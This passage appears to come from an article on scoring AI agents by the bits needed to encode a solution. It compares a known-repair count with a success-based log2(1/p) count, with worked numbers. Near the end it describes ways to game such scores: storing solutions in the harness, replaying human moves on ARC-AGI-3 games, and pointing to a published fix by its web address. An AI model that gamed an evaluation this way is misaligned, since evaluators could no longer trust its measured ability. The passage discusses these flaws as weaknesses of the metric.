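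Pretraining still matters for agents. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. OpenAI's curve measures only the first of these. When Xi and colleagues trained a model to shop on a simulated website, its success rate rose by 58 points, while its pretraining loss, which depends only on the base model, did not change.

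### Counting an agent's bits

*Agentic System as Compressor* (June 2026) applies the idea to whole agents and measures them in bits. There is more than one way to count the bits, and the choice determines which skills improve an agent's score.

The most direct measure is the number of bits needed to reproduce a known solution with the agent's help. If a programmer's repair to a piece of software is 400 tokens long, a base model with a loss of 1.3 bits per token needs 520 bits to encode it. An agent that can run the program might find the fault, then write and test four possible repairs. If one is identical to the programmer's, two bits are enough to identify it. The ability to act can therefore greatly reduce the number of bits needed. But this measure rewards imitation of one particular solution, so an agent whose repair works equally well but uses different variable names would still need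 many more bits to match the programmer's text.

A count based on success avoids that. Let a sender and a receiver run identical copies of the agent with the same list of random numbers, so that its first attempt is the same on both sides, and likewise its second and third. The sender checks the attempts and transmits the number of the first one that succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this takes on average about

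$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits, plus at most one and a half. The main term is 0 bits for an agent that always succeeds, 1 bit for one that succeeds half the time, and 10 bits for one that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.

This scale separates weak agents whose success rates look almost the same. On a very hard task, success rates of 0.1% and 1% both look like failure, yet they are 3.3 bits apart, the same distance as between 10% and 100%. However, a tester needs thousands of attempts to measure a rate of 0.1%. The count also ignores failed attempts, except for the bits needed to record how many there were, although a failed attempt on a real website or a company's server can do damage.

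For both counts, the tester must decide what belongs to the agent and whether to include its size, as the Hutter Prize includes the size of the unpacking program. If the size is included, a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each adds 1.1 trillion bits, which makes a saving of 500 bits on one repair negligible. If it is left out, a developer can store solutions in the harness, like the program that replays human moves on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Internet access makes this worse, because if someone has published the programmer's repair, the shortest message is its web address, and an agent that can only open web pages would get an excellent score.
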